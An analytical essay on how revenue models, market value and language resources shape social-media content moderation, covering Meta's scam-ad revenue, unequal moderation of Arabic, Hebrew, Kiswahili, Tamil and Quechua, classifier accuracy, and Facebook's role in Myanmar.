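Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022), in *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, modelled this choice. They place potential users evenly on a scale from 0 (mild) to 1 (extreme) and assume that people post content as extreme as they are. A user at point *x* gains α*x* from posting, so extreme users get the most out of being heard. Reading is worth at most *v*, and every post more extreme than the reader reduces that. The platform removes all posts above a cutoff *y*, and people who know they will lose their posts stay away. For everyone else,

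value of joining = α*x* + *v* − (*y*² − *x*²)/2

An ad-funded platform in the model earns the same from every user, so it wants as many as possible. Suppose *v* is 0.32 and α is 0.2. Without moderation, everyone below 0.43 finds the platform too unpleasant, and 57% of potential users join. If the platform removes everything above 0.8, it loses the most extreme fifth but gains all the mild users, and 80% join. A stricter cutoff would only lose people, since everyone below 0.8 has already joined. Liu and colleagues prove that an ad-funded platform moderates only if α is below √(2*v*), which is 0.8 here, meaning that people must care enough about what they read compared with being able to post.

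A subscription platform also has to consider how much each user will pay. The table applies the paper's formulas to two values of α, keeping *v* at 0.32.

| Value of posting (α) | Funding | Posts removed | Who joins | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Advertising | Above 0.80 | The mildest 80% | None |
| 0.2 | Subscription | Above 0.46 | The mildest 46% | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | Advertising | Above 0.80 | The mildest 80% | None |
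| 0.5 | Subscription | None | The most extreme 33% | 0.38 |

When posting matters little to users, the subscription platform moderates more strictly than the advertising-funded one, because people will pay for a milder feed. When posting matters more, it removes nothing and charges a high fee to the users who most want to be heard and are hardest to offend. Replacing advertising with subscriptions could therefore make a platform much safer or much worse.

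Liu and colleagues checked this against real companies by collecting the moderation policies of 103 platforms. Only two did not moderate, and both relied on subscriptions. Among the platforms that did moderate, those funded by ads tended to have less restrictive rules than those funded by subscriptions. These results fit the model, but the first rests on only two platforms, and written policies are weak evidence of how rules are enforced.

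The model also gives a reason to doubt an ad-funded company that blames under-enforcement on poor technology. Extreme users may still join if they have some chance of escaping an unreliable classifier, and the company can show them ads. A more accurate classifier can drive them away, so in the model an ad-funded platform does not always gain from improving its classifier, while a subscription platform always does.

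Liu and colleagues leave out the cost of moderation and the fact that advertisers will pay more to reach some people than others. They also assume that abuse puts readers off, but a later experiment casts doubt on this.

### What happened when researchers hid toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people in the United States in July 2022, mostly through Twitter ads, and had them install a browser extension. The extension recorded everyone's normal use for two weeks. For the next six weeks, it hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from 391 of them, without telling them. It hid any post or comment that a classifier predicted at least 30% of people would call toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. This removed 7% of what these users would otherwise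 have seen and cut the average toxicity of their feeds by 73%.

They used the platforms less, and their time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%. They saw 27% fewer ads on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter, which the researchers estimate cost the two companies $440 in total. They also spent 1.8 minutes more per day on other sites, chiefly social media such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. A platform that cleans up its content may therefore lose some attention to competitors that don't.

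The average toxicity of what the treated users wrote also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, although the extension never hid their own posts. If a platform hid toxic posts from everyone, this effect could grow, because each user would also read less toxic replies from others.

A second experiment, with 4,120 people, suggests why toxic posts hold attention. People who saw more toxic posts were 6 percentage points more likely to open the comments, but there was some evidence that they wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one. Swearing without hatred had no such effect. So curiosity may lead people to click on something they would rather not have seen.

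This is good evidence that hiding abuse can reduce engagement within weeks. It does not refute the model, because the sample included only existing users, not people who had left Twitter because of abuse, and six weeks is too short to show whether a calmer site would attract them back. The extension also worked only on desktop browsers and hid fairly mild rudeness along with serious abuse. A platform that removed only threats might lose much less engagement.

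A follow-up study casts doubt on whether readers benefit when toxic posts are hidden. For *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (2026), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks in a study of 664 people. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding the same amount of harmless material had no such effect. Loneliness also rose, and the harm was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, so the researchers think the filter was also removing part of people's social life.

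The study measured the effect on people who read toxic posts, most of whom are probably not the targets of those posts. If moderation mainly benefits the targets and people outside the platform, while readers and advertisers notice little improvement, a company has even less commercial reason to pay for it.

### The arithmetic of a language

The financial reason to protect users is weakest where they bring in little revenue. Hemmadi (2021) reported in *The Facebook Papers show just how big it's become* that nearly half of Facebook's $29 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2021 came from the United States and Canada. Almost three-quarters of its 1.9 billion daily users lived outside North America and Europe.

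These figures are old, but they allow a rough comparison. The United States, Canada and Europe together had about 500 million daily users. Dividing the quarter's revenue from the United States and Canada by that number gives about $28 per daily user, which is too low because the 500 million includes Europe's users. Dividing all other revenue by the 1.4 billion users elsewhere gives at most $11 each, which is too high because it includes Europe's revenue but not its users. The true gap was therefore much larger. Facebook later told investors that it intended to stop reporting average revenue per user for Facebook and replace it with figures for all its apps together.

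Suppose a hate-speech classifier and a small review team for one language cost $5 million a year. The revenue figures below are invented.

| People using the platform in this language | Yearly revenue per user | Total revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $200 | $2 billion | 0.25% |
| 10 million | $15 | $150 million | 3.3% |
| 1 million | $200 | $200 million | 2.5% |
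| 1 million | $15 | $15 million | 33% |

If moderation brings in money only by keeping users, the last column also shows the share of revenue that moderation must save to break even. In the first row, the team breaks even if it prevents the loss of one user in 400. In the last row, it must prevent the loss of one in three, which no moderation team is likely to do, even if it protects many people from violence.

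Reviewers' wages are usually lower in poor countries, and a small community writes fewer posts to review. But a classifier needs labelled examples and maintenance whether one million people use it or a hundred million. Companies may also invest ahead of revenue in a country they expect to grow richer, though this does not guarantee equal protection. Facebook treated India as a top priority and had large teams there to protect elections, but users there still lacked safeguards common in English-speaking countries, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A whistleblower’s power* (2021), which carries the *Washington Post*'s findings from the leaked documents.

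These sums are small for Meta as a whole. In the third quarter of 2026, it earned $5 million from advertising about every ten minutes. Meta could pay for every team in the table out of its total profits, so a language lacks a team only if the company requires each market to justify its own protection or has not considered the issue.

### Where the hours went

Leaked documents show that most of Facebook's work against misinformation went to the United States. One summary from 2020 put the share at 84%, with 16% for the rest of the world, including India, France and Italy. The *Atlantic*, cited in the National Endowment for Democracy's *Digital Directions* (2021), reported that 90% of users lived outside the United States, but 13% of staff hours spent on misinformation went to those places. By these figures, the United States got between 47 and 60 times as much of this work per user as the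 rest of the world.

Business Insider's *Facebook spent the equivalent of 319 years labeling or removing false and* (2021), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Facebook spent 2.8 million hours on this work for the United States in 2020. If that was 87% of the total, the rest of the world received about 420,000 hours, equivalent to roughly 200 full-time jobs.

Both percentages cover misinformation only, so they do not show how Facebook divided its work on hate speech, terrorism or child abuse. They also come from the year of an American presidential election, when the imbalance may have been unusually large. Facebook's spokeswoman did not dispute the split, but said the company had made progress and had hired more people with expertise in particular countries, including former aid workers with experience of Myanmar and Ethiopia.

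Hemmadi concluded that the company allocated moderation by revenue rather than population, but revenue explains only part of the allocation. The United States and Canada together brought in about half of the revenue, while the United States alone received at least 84% of the work on misinformation. The company's executives also lived among American politicians and journalists, who could do it more damage than most foreign ones.

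### TikTok's rules on who looked appealing

Commercial value can also determine whose posts a platform promotes. In March 2020 the Intercept published internal TikTok rules that required moderators to keep certain videos out of the For You feed, where most users discover new accounts. The rules covered videos of people whom moderators judged ugly, videos of people with visible disabilities, and videos filmed in run-down homes. The stated reason was that new users would find such videos less attractive.

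TikTok replied that most of the rules were no longer in use or had never been in force, and that they had been an early, blunt attempt to prevent bullying. Preventing bullying is a plausible motive for limiting the reach of disabled users, although doing so punishes the likely victims. That motive does not explain a rule about shabby housing, or why the rules mentioned attracting new users. Nobody outside the company knows how widely moderators applied the rules.

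These people had broken no rules. The company could have removed the restriction without a better classifier, as long as it accepted that some newcomers might find the feed less glamorous.

### How much revenue Meta would give up to stop scams

Enforcing rules against scam advertising directly reduces revenue, because the people who break the rules are paying customers. Three Reuters investigations in late 2025, reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, described how Meta handled this. Internal documents projected that about 10% of Meta's 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Staff estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day.

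Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. If the estimates were accurate, nine out of ten advertisers with a score of 90% would be fraudsters, yet all ten could keep advertising. Meta charged such advertisers more in its ad auctions, so their ads ran less often but Meta earned more from each one that ran. The company said tests showed that scam reports fell and revenue fell slightly.

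According to a February document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers in the first half of 2025 could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million. A separate document put Meta's revenue from just the scam ads with higher legal risk at $3.5 billion every six months. If the team had used the whole limit on those ads, it could have removed less than 4% of them by value. In practice it could have removed even less, because revenue from honest ads blocked by mistake also counted towards the limit.

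Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. This doesn't show that scams fell by as much, especially as staff had estimated in 2023 that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudulent messages, which could discourage people from reporting.

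Meta's treatment of Chinese advertisers suggests that it could have done more to protect users. In 2024 these advertisers brought in over $18 billion, about 19% of it from banned ads aimed at people in other countries. A special team cut that share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then asked the team to pause, which a document attributed to a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck". By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including in China.

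The documents also show that some countries got more protection because executives decided in October 2024 to concentrate on places where they feared regulators would act soon. One was Taiwan, with 23 million people, which ordered platforms to verify the identity of every advertiser and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's profit there, and the company complied. A small market can therefore get strong protection if its government threatens large enough fines.

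When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its systems showed the ads more often in the advertiser's other target countries, and staff noted that the harm would move with the ads. Verifying every advertiser worldwide would have prevented this, but staff estimated that it would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue. Meta decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it. Stone said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other tools.

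### Cuts since 2023

Several companies have reduced moderation since 2023. According to the documents Reuters obtained, layoffs at Meta had by 2023 removed everyone on a team that handled complaints about brand misuse. Meta was also spending so heavily on virtual reality and AI that it restricted safety staff's use of computing power. Stone said that the company had since substantially increased the number of people working on scam ads.

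Elon Musk dismissed much of Twitter's moderation staff after buying the company in October 2022, and many advertisers said they worried about their ads appearing beside offensive posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues note that the price of a thousand ad views fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, but reached $2.23 in 2024. They suggest that advertisers may respond only weakly to toxic content. Prices alone can't establish that, because they don't show how many ads Twitter sold.

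In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and let users write notes on misleading posts instead. Meta also lifted some restrictions on what people could say about immigration and gender. Its automated systems would look for serious violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, and the company would wait for a user's report before acting on milder ones. Zuckerberg said the old approach had led to too many mistakes and too much censorship.

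Meta's own report for the first quarter of 2025 showed the expected trade-off between enforcing rules by mistake and missing harmful content. Mistaken enforcement in the United States fell by about half from the previous quarter. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose from 6 or 7 views per 10,000 to 7 or 8, and violent and graphic content rose from 6 or 7 to about 9. Meta attributed the increases partly to people sharing more of this material, so the policy may not have caused all of the increase.

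These figures probably understate the effect on the people covered by the relaxed rules. Insults that Meta now allows no longer count as violations, so their spread cannot raise the reported rate.

Meta withdrew its fact-checking programme first from the United States, its most valuable market, so a market's value does not fully explain how much protection it receives. Fact-checkers there were unpopular with the party that had just won the presidency. In 2025, American politics helped to end part of the misinformation work that it had helped to concentrate in the country in 2020.

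## Why moderation works worse in most languages

When a company spends little on a language, every stage of moderation works worse. People who know the language have to translate the rules, identify the language of each post, label examples for the classifier, keep up with new slurs, review doubtful cases and hear appeals. A failure at one stage carries over into the next.

Suppose a platform removes a hateful post only if software recognises its language, a classifier flags it and a reviewer understands it. If these steps succeed 99%, 80% and 95% of the time in English (all the rates here are invented), the platform removes about 75% of hateful English posts. If the rates for another language are 80%, 60% and 75%, it removes only 36%. A classifier as good as the English one would raise that to 48%, closing less than a third of the gap.

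Moderation works worst in low-resource languages, which have little digital text or labelled data for training models, even if many people speak them. About 16% of people worldwide speak English, but nearly 64% of websites are in English, according to *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025). The paper compares four studies of low-resource languages by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights organisation.

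### Four languages and 562 users

The Center's researchers interviewed moderators, company staff, activists and professional content creators. They also surveyed frequent social media users in ten countries between April 2024 and March 2025.

| Language | Approximate number of speakers | People surveyed | Worried about hate speech | Had posts removed or restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maghrebi Arabic (Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia) | 100 million | 111 | 77% | 41% |
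| Kiswahili (Kenya, Tanzania) | 80 million | 143 | 76% | 22% |
| Tamil (India, Sri Lanka) | 80 million | 147 | 82% | 58% |
| Quechua (Peru, Ecuador, Bolivia) | 10 million | 161 | 77% | 42% |

These figures don't measure how often platforms make mistakes. Some removals were probably correct, and Kiswahili speakers often said they had broken the rules. The surveys had no comparison group of English speakers, and their samples were not representative. In the Quechua survey, for example, 85% of respondents had a university degree.

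The interviews are more useful because they show how particular mistakes happen and how both kinds can affect the same person. One user repeatedly reported a harassing post, but the platform left it up. When the user posted screenshots of the abuse, the platform took them down.

### From the rulebook to the reviewer

Most American platforms write one set of rules, usually in English, and apply it worldwide. For Quechua, companies translated the rules into Spanish, and moderators then tried to translate them into Quechua. *Our Content Should Be Treated Differently* (Thakur, 2026) draws on 15 interviews, including one with a moderator who helped with this work. When Quechua had no equivalent for a prohibited term, she had to write a report explaining why a Quechua expression was just as bad as the Spanish one. The company wanted lists of hateful words, but she said hatred in Quechua is usually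 expressed in a phrase or concept.

Sometimes moderation fails because the rules omit a form of abuse, and even a perfect translation would not fix that. Tamil speakers told the Center's researchers that platforms ignored caste-based harassment because rules written in the United States did not list caste as a protected characteristic.

TikTok adapts some of its rules to each region. Its moderators removed videos from the Gulf that showed women in short sleeves, but not similar videos from Tunisia. Videos about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, could stay up if they came from Kenya but not from Tanzania. Regional rules take account of local norms but make them harder to challenge, and moderators said that they often forgot which rule applied where. Companies with global rules argue that uniformity helps them resist governments that want to silence critics, though Elswah and colleagues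 leave open whether this is true.

Moderation software has to recognise the language of a post before it can choose a classifier or a reviewer. This is difficult when people mix languages or write them in another alphabet. Many North Africans write Arabic in Latin letters and numerals, a style called Arabizi, and switch to French mid-sentence. Tamil speakers often write Tamil in Latin letters and mix it with English.

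Some companies avoid the problem by translating posts automatically. Tamil moderators had to review English translations without knowing what the original language was. A company representative said that software sometimes translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. If the translation turns a slur into a harmless word, the reviewer cannot tell.

Classifiers also need examples of everyday writing. Much of the available Tamil text comes from government documents and classical literature, which have little in common with arguments on Facebook. Grammar adds to the difficulty. The Kiswahili word *tupatane*, "let us meet each other", combines *tu-* (we), *-pat-* (get or meet) and *-ane* (each other). Models that split words by patterns common in English can cut such a word in the wrong places and lose its meaning.

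Labelling errors cause further mistakes. Elswah (2024), in *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*, reports that companies' contractors often hired people who did not speak the dialect to label North African posts. Content creators in the region also noticed that Instagram immediately hid comments containing "Allah Akbar" (God is the greatest). People say it in prayer and to express joy, though it can appear in posts that praise terrorism. A researcher at a social media company guessed that nobody who understood the phrase was present when the company trained the model, which would explain why nobody caught such an obvious mistake.

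Even a well-trained classifier soon becomes outdated. Sheng, a form of Kiswahili that young people speak in Nairobi, takes new words from songs and memes, so a slur may spread before anyone has labelled it. TikTok's Arabic moderators had to keep updating their own list of slurs.

Users also change how they write to avoid moderation. Some North Africans leave out the dots that distinguish Arabic letters, or use a watermelon emoji for the Palestinian flag. Some Quechua speakers post in Quechua whatever they think a platform would remove in Spanish. People use these methods because they expect unfair removals, but the same methods can hide abuse. Retraining a model to recognise these methods may therefore catch more abuse but also remove more legitimate political speech.

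### Reviewers who don't speak the dialect

A human reviewer can correct a classifier's mistake only if they understand the post. Companies outsource most review to contractors, who often hire people for their English and then assign them a whole region. A Tunisian moderator might have to judge posts from the Gulf. In Nairobi, contractors hired mostly Kenyans to review Kiswahili from all over East Africa, partly to avoid arranging visas. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (2024) gives the example of *shoga*, which can mean "friend" in Tanzania but is more likely to mean "gay" in Kenya. A Kenyan reviewer could easily mistake a Tanzanian's greeting for an insult.

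Moderators also have little time to look anything up. Some had to review 700 to 1,000 cases a day, or one every 25 to 36 seconds over seven working hours. In the Maghreb, moderators earned the equivalent of $400 to $600 a month, and some needed medication to cope with what they had seen. Many left, and their replacements had to learn the rules and slurs. One moderator told Elswah that most mistakes came from not understanding the language, and that managers kept "a blind eye on it".

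TikTok moderators said that people, not software, reviewed posts by users with hundreds of thousands of followers. Where the software works poorly, its mistakes therefore mainly affect ordinary users.

Reports and appeals should expose these mistakes, but they depend on the same reviewers. A Tanzanian content creator reported a Facebook account impersonating one of her relatives and got no result for a month. She then emailed someone she knew at Meta, and the account was gone in less than two hours, so Meta could evidently judge a Kiswahili account once someone looked at it.

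People without such contacts often turn to local campaign groups, some of which have a direct channel to the companies. Advocates in the Maghreb said that even requests made through these channels could take months. Because platforms train classifiers on reviewers' decisions, a wrong removal that nobody overturns may also lead the classifier to repeat the mistake.

### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

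The best-documented case of unequal moderation concerns Arabic and Hebrew during the Israeli-Palestinian conflict of May 2021. Protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem led to clashes, rocket attacks on Israel and Israeli airstrikes on Gaza. Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing or hiding their posts. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, recommended an independent examination of whether Meta had moderated the two languages without bias.

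Meta commissioned a review from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), an organisation that advises large companies. BSR examined internal data and individual cases, and interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by the conflict. In September 2022 it reported that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. Meta's software also flagged possible violations in Arabic at a much higher rate.

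BSR attributed the higher rate of flagging largely to Meta having a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, and to Meta's rules incorporating legal obligations concerning groups that governments had designated as terrorist. A former Meta employee told Elswah that the company had built its list of dangerous organisations from American, EU and British lists, and that any bias in it came from those lists.

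Those lists also contributed to one of the most damaging mistakes. An employee in the department that managed outsourced work took terms from an updated US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. This hid the hashtag from search results while people were using it to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, which Israeli police had entered on 7 May. Meta learned of the block on 11 May and published an explanation the next day. The error was possible because nobody was adequately checking such changes, as BSR found.

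BSR suggested two other possible causes for Meta to investigate. The Arabic classifiers may have made more mistakes with Palestinian Arabic, and posts may have gone to reviewers who did not understand the dialect. Both would fit what moderators later described in North Africa, but BSR did not establish how much either contributed.

In Hebrew, by contrast, Meta left up more rule-breaking posts because it had no classifier and had lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the violence. The number of cases peaked at up to ten times the usual level, and Meta did not have enough reviewers in either language.

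A Palestinian could therefore lose a harmless post in Arabic while a post in Hebrew calling for violence against Palestinians stayed up. Meta also left up some Arabic posts that praised Hamas or incited violence against Israelis, and it wrongly removed posts by some Israelis.

A wrong removal could keep causing harm after the crisis. Meta gave users a strike for each violation, and strikes could make their accounts harder to find or push their later posts down the feed. Meta told users when it had made their accounts harder to search for, but not when it had ranked their posts lower. It cancelled mistaken strikes when users appealed successfully, but users who did not appeal kept theirs. Strikes for praising a terrorist organisation carried heavier penalties than those for hate speech or inciting violence. BSR found that this made mistakes especially serious for journalists and activists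 trying to report events.

BSR published no error rates, because the data were not reliable enough to disclose in detail. Meta also had no estimate of how common rule-breaking posts were in each country, so nobody could say how many posts should have been removed. The review is good evidence that Meta treated the two languages differently, but not of how large the difference was.

### What Meta changed

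BSR made 21 recommendations. In its final update, Meta (2025) says it has fully implemented 16, is still working on one and will take no further action on four. But four of the 16 were things Meta was already doing before the review, and it also counts recommendations as "complete" when it only ever agreed to carry them out in part.

The most important change for Arabic came in November 2024, three and a half years after the crisis, when Meta launched a system that detects a post's dialect and prioritises sending the post to moderators likely to understand it. Meta decided on this after an internal assessment found that it would make moderation of the most serious Arabic content more precise. Meta says it expects fewer errors, but its update includes no measurements.

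Meta also dropped two recommendations that would have made errors easier to notice. One was to tell users more specifically how a post had broken the rules. Meta says it already does this in the vast majority of cases and has higher priorities than extending it to the others. The other was to track how much hate speech targets particular groups. BSR had found that Meta could not tell whether antisemitic posts increased in May 2021, because it did not record which groups hate speech targeted. Meta says it lacks the resources to do so.

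Interviews from spring 2024 suggest that many of the problems persisted. Moderators for both Meta and TikTok told Elswah that they were still reviewing posts in dialects from across the Arab world and that this caused frequent errors. Most of the North African users in the study said that the war in Gaza had brought the heaviest censorship they had experienced. One Moroccan influencer said that their Instagram stories usually had about 20,000 viewers, but those that mentioned Palestine had barely 1,000.

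If a fall of that size happened repeatedly, it is unlikely to be chance, but language may not be the cause. Meta had announced that it would stop recommending political posts on Instagram, which would also reduce their audience. The interviews took place before Meta introduced dialect routing, so they cannot show whether the routing has helped.

### How many moderators speak each language

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on the duties of online services, has made it possible to compare companies' staffing. According to the European Commission, the largest platforms must report at least every six months on their moderation teams, including which languages the moderators know.

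In the first half of 2026, TikTok had 3,738 moderators for its 189 million monthly users in the EU (Shopifreaks, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, 2026), or one for about 51,000 users. In late 2023, it had 6,287 moderators for about 136 million users, or one for about 22,000.

The total number of moderators also does not show how unevenly they are spread across languages. Kroet (2024) reported that TikTok had no moderators dedicated to Maltese or Irish in the first half of 2024, although both are official EU languages. At that time the company was reducing its English, French and German teams and adding moderators not assigned to any language.

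X's first report, from 2023, showed a much greater imbalance. Fewer than 10% of its 2,294 moderators mainly spoke a language other than English, according to The Daily Dot. X had 115 million users in the EU, but only 81 moderators for German, 52 for French, 20 for Spanish and 2 for Italian.

*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares languages more fairly by dividing the number of moderators by the volume of posts in each language. For the same amount of content, languages of the Global South had on average 55% as many moderators as English on YouTube, and 7.5% as many on X. The study also found that some languages, including Greek, Czech and Romanian, had no dedicated moderators even though users could select them for the app's menus.

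The Media Leader also reported that, for the same number of posts on X, Arabic had 7% as many moderators as English, and Portuguese had 9%. Bulgarian had more moderators per post than English, but only because it had so few posts, about 92,000 a day for a single moderator. Italian had a similar number of moderators for 78 times as many posts, or about 7.2 million a day.

The Bulgarian case shows why a good ratio may not be enough. One person cannot cover nights and holidays or check their own decisions on appeal. A small language needs a minimum number of reviewers even if its users post little, which is another reason it costs more to protect each user.

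### When AI replaces the reviewers

Staff numbers matter less if software can moderate well. Multilingual language models are promising because they can apply what they learn from languages with plenty of text to languages with very little, including those for which a company would never have hired a team. Meta says its newer systems cover the languages of nearly everyone online, so the gap in coverage has narrowed considerably.

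A model can cover a language and still be inaccurate in it. In a small test, Thakur trained XLM-RoBERTa, a model built from text in 100 languages, to recognise several kinds of abuse aimed at women, using labelled posts in English and Spanish. The table shows how it performed on other labelled posts from the same collections.

| Category | Precision | Recall | Labelled posts in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
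| Misogynistic threats | 71% | 81% | 275 |
| Hate speech | 43% | 43% | 21 |
| Sexual harassment | 29% | 38% | 32 |

In two of the best-resourced languages in the world, the model was fairly good at recognising threats but wrong about most of the posts it labelled as hate speech or sexual harassment. There were so few examples of those two categories that their scores are imprecise, and the shortage probably also made the categories harder to learn.

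Thakur then applied the model to 28,625 comments on the TikTok and YouTube accounts of six women who post about Quechua language and culture. The model flagged 15.3% of the comments as abusive. But about 31% of the comments were wholly or mostly in Quechua, and Thakur did not trust the model in that language. When Thakur limited the analysis to Spanish and English comments and to predictions with a probability of at least 70%, the share flagged as abusive fell to 5.9%. This narrower analysis left out comments in Quechua, the language the women were trying to promote.

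Even in Spanish, the model's labels depended heavily on context. Most of the comments it classified as threats were questions from strangers about where a woman lived or where they could meet her. One such question may be friendly, but a woman who receives hundreds has reason to be frightened. A system that judges each comment separately will either miss that pattern or punish people who meant no harm.

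XLM-RoBERTa is much older and smaller than the models leading companies now use, so these scores probably understate what the best systems can do. They also show that moderation is difficult for reasons other than language. Thakur collected only comments that the platforms had left up, and many of the abusive ones were in Spanish. But one of the women said that platforms blocked certain words in Spanish or English while leaving up their Quechua equivalents, so she had to filter those herself.

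Companies' own tests may not reveal such weaknesses. Elswah and colleagues found that platforms relied on machine-translated benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. A model that recognises translated English insults can still miss a caste slur that has no English equivalent. Researchers who work on Tamil, Kiswahili and Quechua have built better test sets from posts by native speakers, but they told the Center that companies rarely used them.

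TikTok's results show how much an average can hide. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, its automated systems handled 93.8% of rule-breaking content without prior human review in the second half of 2025, and the company later confirmed that 97.6% of those decisions were accurate. If both figures apply to the roughly 112 million items TikTok removed in that period, software wrongly removed about 2.5 million.

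If one language accounted for 1% of the automated removals and half of those were mistakes, overall accuracy would fall by only about half a percentage point. The accuracy figure also leaves out any abuse that TikTok's systems missed.

EU reports include some accuracy figures for individual languages. However, according to a College of Europe policy brief, the language requirements mainly follow the official languages of member states, which leaves out Arabic. They also leave out Tamil, Kiswahili and Quechua. None of the figures distinguishes between dialects.

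Meta's employees have complained that the systems replacing human reviewers struggle in languages other than English. The company's overall test results cannot show whether they are right; checking that requires people who speak those languages. According to its *DSA Transparency Report*, X has human reviewers individually check a sample of a new model's decisions before launch. A company that dismisses its last reviewers for a language loses the people who could tell it whether the software works in that language.

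## Engagement ranking and weak moderation in Myanmar and Ethiopia

Facebook had few reviewers who could read Burmese when Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a largely Muslim minority, out of the country in 2017. During the war that began in northern Ethiopia in November 2020, Facebook had about 25 moderators for Ethiopian posts. In both countries, the feed favoured posts likely to draw engagement, so it could promote hateful posts that moderation had missed.

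Each of these failures makes the other worse. Take the invented removal rates from the earlier example, 75% of hateful posts in English and 36% in a poorly served language. Suppose also that a hateful post that stays up gets 10,000 views in a chronological feed and 30,000 in an engagement-ranked one. For every 100 hateful posts, people would see them this many times:

| Share removed | Chronological feed | Engagement-ranked feed | Views added by ranking |
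|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 250,000 | 750,000 | 500,000 |
| 36% | 640,000 | 1,920,000 | 1,280,000 |

In the example, ranking adds more than two and a half times as many views of hateful posts where moderation is weak as where it is stronger. The example assumes that ranking triples a post's audience, but the true figure for Myanmar or Ethiopia is not public. Armed forces and politicians in both countries also had their own reasons to attack civilians, so a large audience for hateful posts does not by itself show that Facebook increased the violence.

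### Myanmar before and during 2017

Myanmar came online quickly. Under military rule, a SIM card could cost hundreds of dollars. After foreign phone companies began service in 2014, the price fell to about $1.50, and within a few years roughly 20 million people were using Facebook. Many had never used another website. UN investigators later wrote that for most users "Facebook is the Internet".

The danger was visible by July 2014, when a false accusation that a Muslim tea-shop owner had raped a Buddhist employee spread on Facebook and two people died in riots in Mandalay. The rioting stopped soon after the authorities blocked Facebook, but they also imposed a curfew, so the timing does not show how much the block contributed.

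In August 2017 a Rohingya armed group attacked about 30 police posts. The army responded by burning villages, killing and raping civilians, and forcing survivors into Bangladesh. UN investigators considered 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate.

The army also ran a covert propaganda operation. The *New York Times* reported in October 2018 that as many as 700 people had worked on it. They built Facebook pages that seemed to be about pop stars and other celebrities, attracted followers, and then used the pages to spread false and inflammatory stories, many about the Rohingya. In September 2017 they sent messages to both Buddhists and Muslims warning that the other group was about to attack.

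In August 2018, a year after the expulsions began, Facebook removed 52 pages and 18 accounts with almost 12 million followers between them. It also banned the army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing. It later removed entertainment and beauty pages with 1.35 million followers after confirming that they had links to the army. The covert operation is therefore well documented, but pages with that many followers could have reached a large audience through a chronological feed, so there is reason for caution in attributing its reach to ranking.

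Facebook had little capacity to review posts in Burmese. Reuters reported in August 2018 that the company had one Burmese-speaking reviewer in 2014 and two in early 2015. Its translation tool turned a post calling for the killing of Muslims into an English sentence about a rainbow, so an English-speaking reviewer who relied on the tool would have had no reason to remove the post. By the time of the report, Facebook had about 60 Burmese speakers reviewing posts and planned to have 100 by the end of the year.

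Text encoding also made automated moderation harder in Myanmar. Computers store text as numbers, and the international standard, Unicode, assigns each number to the same character everywhere. Most phones in Myanmar used a font called Zawgyi, which assigned many of those numbers to different characters. The same Burmese slur could therefore reach Facebook as two different strings of numbers, depending on the phone, and a classifier that had learned the Unicode version would miss the Zawgyi one. Facebook could solve much of this by converting all text to one encoding before analysing it, but it introduced automatic conversion only around 2019.

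### What investigators concluded about Myanmar

In August 2018, a UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission said that Myanmar's top generals should be investigated for genocide. It called Facebook a "useful instrument" for people spreading hate and described the company's response as "slow and ineffective".

The mission tested Facebook's response itself by reporting a post that called a human rights defender a national traitor for supposedly cooperating with the mission. People commenting on the post had called for his death. The mission reported it four times, and each time Facebook answered that the post did not break its rules. Facebook removed it weeks later, after the mission went through a contact at the company, but copies continued to circulate.

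The mission called for an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to violence, and regretted that the company could not provide figures on hate speech in Myanmar. Marzuki Darusman, who led the mission, had told reporters in March 2018 that social media had played a "determining role". News reports often repeated that phrase, but the mission did not go that far in its written report.

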